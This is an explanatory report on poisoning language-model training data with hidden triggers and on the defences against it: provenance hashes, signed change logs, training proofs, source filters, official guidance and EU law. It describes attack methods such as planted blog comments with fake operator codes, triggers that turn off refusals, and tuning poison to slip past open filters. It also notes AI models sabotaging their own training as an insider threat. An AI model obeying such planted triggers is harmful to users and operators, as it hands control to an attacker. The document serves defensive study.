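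Models already obey some web pages that imitate a user's style or formatting, so a search for unwarranted obedience would find these imitations before it found a planted trigger. Testing each candidate on several unrelated models should help, because an imitation would probably work on many of them, while an attacker's secret trigger should work only on models trained on the poisoned data.

### Cues made of ordinary words

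A cue in ordinary language is harder to find than a rare string, partly because there are so many possible phrases. 10,000 common words can form 10²⁰ five-word sequences, though most make no sense. The trigger may not be one continuous phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack that spreads several smaller strings across a conversation.

Ordinary phrases also stand out less in the text a model leaks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a request, and only one related to the backdoor. That text, a question about a book title, lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger it. Comparing embeddings, as the contest entrants did, would probably be less useful too, because common words appear throughout clean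 training data, so a few poisoned examples should shift their embeddings relatively little.

The search can also produce false alarms. A meaningless string should have no effect on an unpoisoned model, but a phrase such as "the account owner has approved this" may affect one because of its ordinary meaning, so the tester would again need comparable models.

A trigger based on the meaning of ordinary language may also respond to related phrases, which can help a searcher find it. When Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger made of names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also switched off refusals in up to 97% of tests. A searcher might therefore notice the backdoor after trying the names of only a few prominent politicians.

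In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the trigger cited a numbered section of an internet technical standard, much as a counterfeit authority cue might cite an official source. The researchers expected the model to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 different openings showed that it had learned something narrower. A searcher who tried other official-sounding citations could therefore miss the real trigger.

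## Records, signatures and laws on where training data comes from

A developer who can't find a trigger in a finished model can still check where its training text came from. Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from, who changed it and when. It can show that a file hasn't changed since someone vouched for it, but not that the text was harmless then.

### One page's journey

Suppose that, in the hotel example, the attacker leaves a comment on a travel blog saying that a certain reference code marks messages from the operator. In March a crawler saves the page. Over the next few months the developer's software extracts the text, filters it, perhaps rewrites it, and packs it into a training file with millions of other documents.

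When the crawler saves the page, it can compute a hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If someone swaps the saved page in April, recomputing the hash reveals the change. But the comment was already on the page in March, so the poisoned page passes the check.

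Someone who can replace both the page and the list of hashes can hide the swap. A digital signature makes this harder. The archive's operator signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The text also changes for legitimate reasons. Extraction strips out menus and rewriting alters the wording, so the text that reaches the model won't match the hash from March. A change log covers this gap by recording each step. To stop anyone from quietly editing the log, each entry eᵢ can include a hash, h, of the entry before it:

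eᵢ = (changeᵢ, hash of the new text, h(eᵢ₋₁))

If each entry in a log is linked to the next, altering an old entry breaks that link. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends a signed log that users can add to but not change. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the data.

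| What happens to the page | Hash | Signature | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker comments before the crawl | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Someone swaps the saved file | Mismatch | Mismatch | No matching entry |
| Someone swaps the file and its hash | No sign | Mismatch | No matching entry |
| An employee with a valid key adds poison and logs it | No sign | Identifies the key | Shows the change and its date |

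The first row is the attack that Graf and colleagues studied, in which the records certify the poisoned data. Hashes work better against the lapsed web addresses that Carlini and colleagues described, because whoever compiled the list of addresses saw the original images and could record their hashes. The NSA points out that an ordinary crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with, and the page can change by any amount between visits.

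### What signing costs

Hashes take up little storage. A common type is 32 bytes long, so one for each of the 38.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's early filtering would fill about 1.2 terabytes, which is very little for a large developer. Getting every person and program that touches the data to use keys and keep the log is harder. The NSA also acknowledges that a log that never deletes anything is awkward when a developer has to remove old material.

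Signing seems far from universal. The NSA advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. Methods for tracking every change to a dataset were still under development in March 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of guidance from eight countries' security agencies.

Publishers can sign models in the same way. This would expose a tampered copy of a well-known company's model, but it wouldn't stop the attack in *Kerkoporta*, where the attacker publishes a poisoned model as their own work and can give it a valid signature.

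### Proving what a model trained on

A signed dataset doesn't show that a developer trained a particular model on it. Researchers have proposed proofs of training data to make that link. In one version, the developer commits to a hash of the data and the code before training and saves checkpoints along the way. An inspector then picks random stretches between checkpoints, reruns them on the stated data and compares the results. If the developer secretly used other data in a share q of the stretches, and the inspector reruns k of them, the chance of picking at least one bad stretch is roughly

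P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Rerunning 10 of a training run's 1,000 stretches takes about 1% of the original computation. If 10% of the stretches are bad, the inspector has a 65% chance of picking at least one. If only one stretch is bad, the chance is 1%, so an insider who slipped in a single poisoned batch would probably escape detection.

Even rerunning the right stretch of training may not reveal an added document. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that randomness in machine learning makes training hard to verify. A rerun may differ slightly from the original for innocent reasons, and one extra document might change the parameters by less than that. The inspector also needs access to data that companies guard closely. No leading developer seems to have published such a proof for a commercial model. A proof would not reveal the hotel comment anyway, because the comment is part of the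 stated data.

Outsiders can use a cruder method called membership inference, which tests whether a model trained on a particular text. In the simplest form that NIST describes, the tester measures the model's loss on the text and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model trained on it. This could help show whether a model trained on a suspicious page, though the signal would probably be weak for one page among billions. The secret responses that Bouaziz and colleagues planted give much stronger evidence, but the dataset's owner has to plant them in advance.

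### Filtering by source

Since a hash can't be used to distinguish a planted comment from a sincere one, Graf and colleagues suggest judging text partly by how it got onto the page. They propose three filters but don't test them.

Current pipelines don't filter comments separately from the article above them. Doing so requires software that can recognise comment sections, and recognising them is easier because so many run on WordPress. An attacker could avoid this filter by running their own websites, as the Pravda network does, or by posting on forums, where users' posts are the main text.

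A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Based on the comment-form counts described earlier, this rule would affect only about 0.8% of the crawl. If the developer used these pages at a tenth of the usual rate, an attacker who relied on them would have to try about 8 million pages instead of 820,000. The rule would do little against an attacker whose software can register accounts. It would also do more harm in languages with little web text, where developers have less data to spare. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could saturate these languages more easily.

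A developer can identify new comments on a page by comparing successive crawls, but this requires storing and matching old copies. Most new comments are innocent, so a filter that flags them would catch a lot of harmless text. The filter also has nothing to compare when the page itself is new. A patient attacker could post a comment and wait until it no longer counts as new, provided no moderator deletes it first.

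The NSA recommends a similar delay for sites such as Wikipedia, which could save its articles in random order or hold new edits until someone reviews them. Either would hinder an attacker who edits an article just before a snapshot, though a reviewer might still approve a subtle change.

For web crawls, the NSA suggests relying on agreement between sites, for example by trusting an image caption only if it appears on many of them. This could backfire with planted comments, because an attacker whose software posts the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites creates that agreement. Removing duplicate documents may not help. It made no difference when Graf and colleagues tried it, probably because each comment was on a different page.

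### Official advice

None of this government guidance is binding, and later research has made some of it outdated. In May 2025, the NSA advised developers to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues' results, published five months later, suggest that simply collecting a larger corpus is a poor defence against backdoors. The NSA also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance indicates an attack and a gradual one indicates ordinary drift in the data, but a backdoor whose trigger never appears would cause neither change.

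The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the eight-country guidance from March 2026 as a revised and expanded version of an earlier publication. The guidance advises organisations to quarantine outside data on isolated machines and test it before use, keep an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the components that went into a system), and write security duties into suppliers' contracts. It also suggests training several models on different datasets and investigating any whose answers stand out. This is expensive, and a backdoored model would give the same answers as the others until someone used the trigger.

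The NCSC-NZ text also reports that attackers are already poisoning training data, but it names no incident. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead describes such attacks as difficult to mount in the real world. Besides Microsoft's Tay, it lists attackers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others who submitted near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that the service would misclassify the program. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and none of the cases involved a hidden phrase in a language model.

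NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance. The March 2025 edition, with a corrected file issued that April, appears to be the latest.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main provision on data poisoning doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data. This provision was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

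The European Union set two new compliance deadlines. Providers of AI systems for listed sensitive uses, such as biometrics and the administration of justice, have until 2 December 2027, and providers of AI covered by existing product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The EU said it changed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before the relevant deadline can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements unless their design changes significantly.

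The travel company's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 might not apply to it. Article 15 also applies to complete AI systems, and a model alone is not one, as the European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* explained when the law was still a draft. A company that only trains a model therefore isn't automatically subject to Article 15.

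Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content, which the 2026 amendment did not postpone. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), this duty applied from 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027. The provision on fines for these developers took effect a year after the duty did, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. A summary can show which kinds of source a developer used, but it can't list billions of pages, so 250 planted comments would never appear in one.

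The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to requiring developers to look for poison in these models. Companies that sign it commit to "checking training data for indications of tampering". This commitment is listed among measures against insider threats, including sabotage by AI models themselves, and doesn't specify how to check or how thoroughly. Signatories also commit to giving relevant training data, where appropriate, to the teams that evaluate their models, which should normally include outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary. The European Union says such codes have limited legal effect, although developers can rely on an approved one to show that they comply with the AI Act.

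The 2026 amendment may matter more after an attack than before one. It lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, inspect records and order a company to keep its data and documents. These powers cover many products whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include a typical chatbot from a large developer. A company can be fined for supplying false information.

### What developers disclose

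Developers of open corpora disclose the most. The Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb teams publish their sources and filtering tools, which let Zhang, Jiang and colleagues find a page from a crawler trap in FineWeb. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker can use the same tools to adjust a planted text until it passes the filters.

Leading commercial developers keep most of these details private. This makes it harder for an attacker to rehearse, but customers have to take the quality of the screening on trust. The NSA would like developers to state how they filter their data and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. No leading commercial developer seems to have published a figure for how much deliberately planted text its filters catch. A company could produce this figure without revealing its filters, by having an outside team add harmless marked documents to the raw data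 and count how many get through.

### If some poison always gets through

A sceptic could argue that this effort is futile because a filter would have to be almost perfect. If 250 documents are enough, an attacker who gets 25,000 to the filter needs only 1% to pass. A stricter filter would also reject more clean documents, and wrongly rejecting 1% of 38.7 billion would discard 387 million. NIST also cites a theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. The NSA calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor".

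A filter that misses some poisoned documents can still defeat a small attack, although the objection is right that it can't guarantee this. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 they used would have stopped it. Hu and colleagues got only a faint effect from 2,500 documents with a harder payload. The attacker can respond by posting more documents, but this takes work and gives moderators more chances to notice.

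Records also help after someone discovers an attack. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack detected in a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. If investigators know the trigger, they can search the corpus for it, then use provenance records to find which sites supplied the matching pages, when the pages arrived and which other models trained on them. If they don't know the trigger, or the poison leaves no visible sign in the text, records can still narrow the search. Suppose the bad behaviour appears in a new model but not in the previous one, and only 2% of the corpus is new. That leaves about 770 million of 38.7 billion documents. If the investigators suspect open comment forms, and these are as common among the new pages as in the whole crawl, about 6 million pages remain, which is few enough for software to examine closely.

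Once a model has been trained on poisoned data, the most reliable remedy is to retrain it without the poison, either from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the poison appeared in training. If the poison was in a fine-tuning dataset, a developer with a good log could identify that checkpoint and avoid repeating pretraining. But if the poison came from the web, the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run, even with a log. When n poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average after a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the training, which is 0.4% for 250 documents.

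Provenance also lets a developer hold a supplier responsible. The NSA recommends that customers consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This leaves a large gap, because a supplier can honestly certify data containing poison that nobody has found. But if a dataset is later found to be poisoned, a signature shows who supplied it, and a contract can oblige the supplier to report the problem and help investigate.

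This should deter an established company or an employee, who has a reputation or a job to lose. It is a much weaker deterrent for a stranger who uploads a dataset under an invented name, because anyone can create a new key. It doesn't apply to the person who left the comment on the travel blog, because that person never signed anything.
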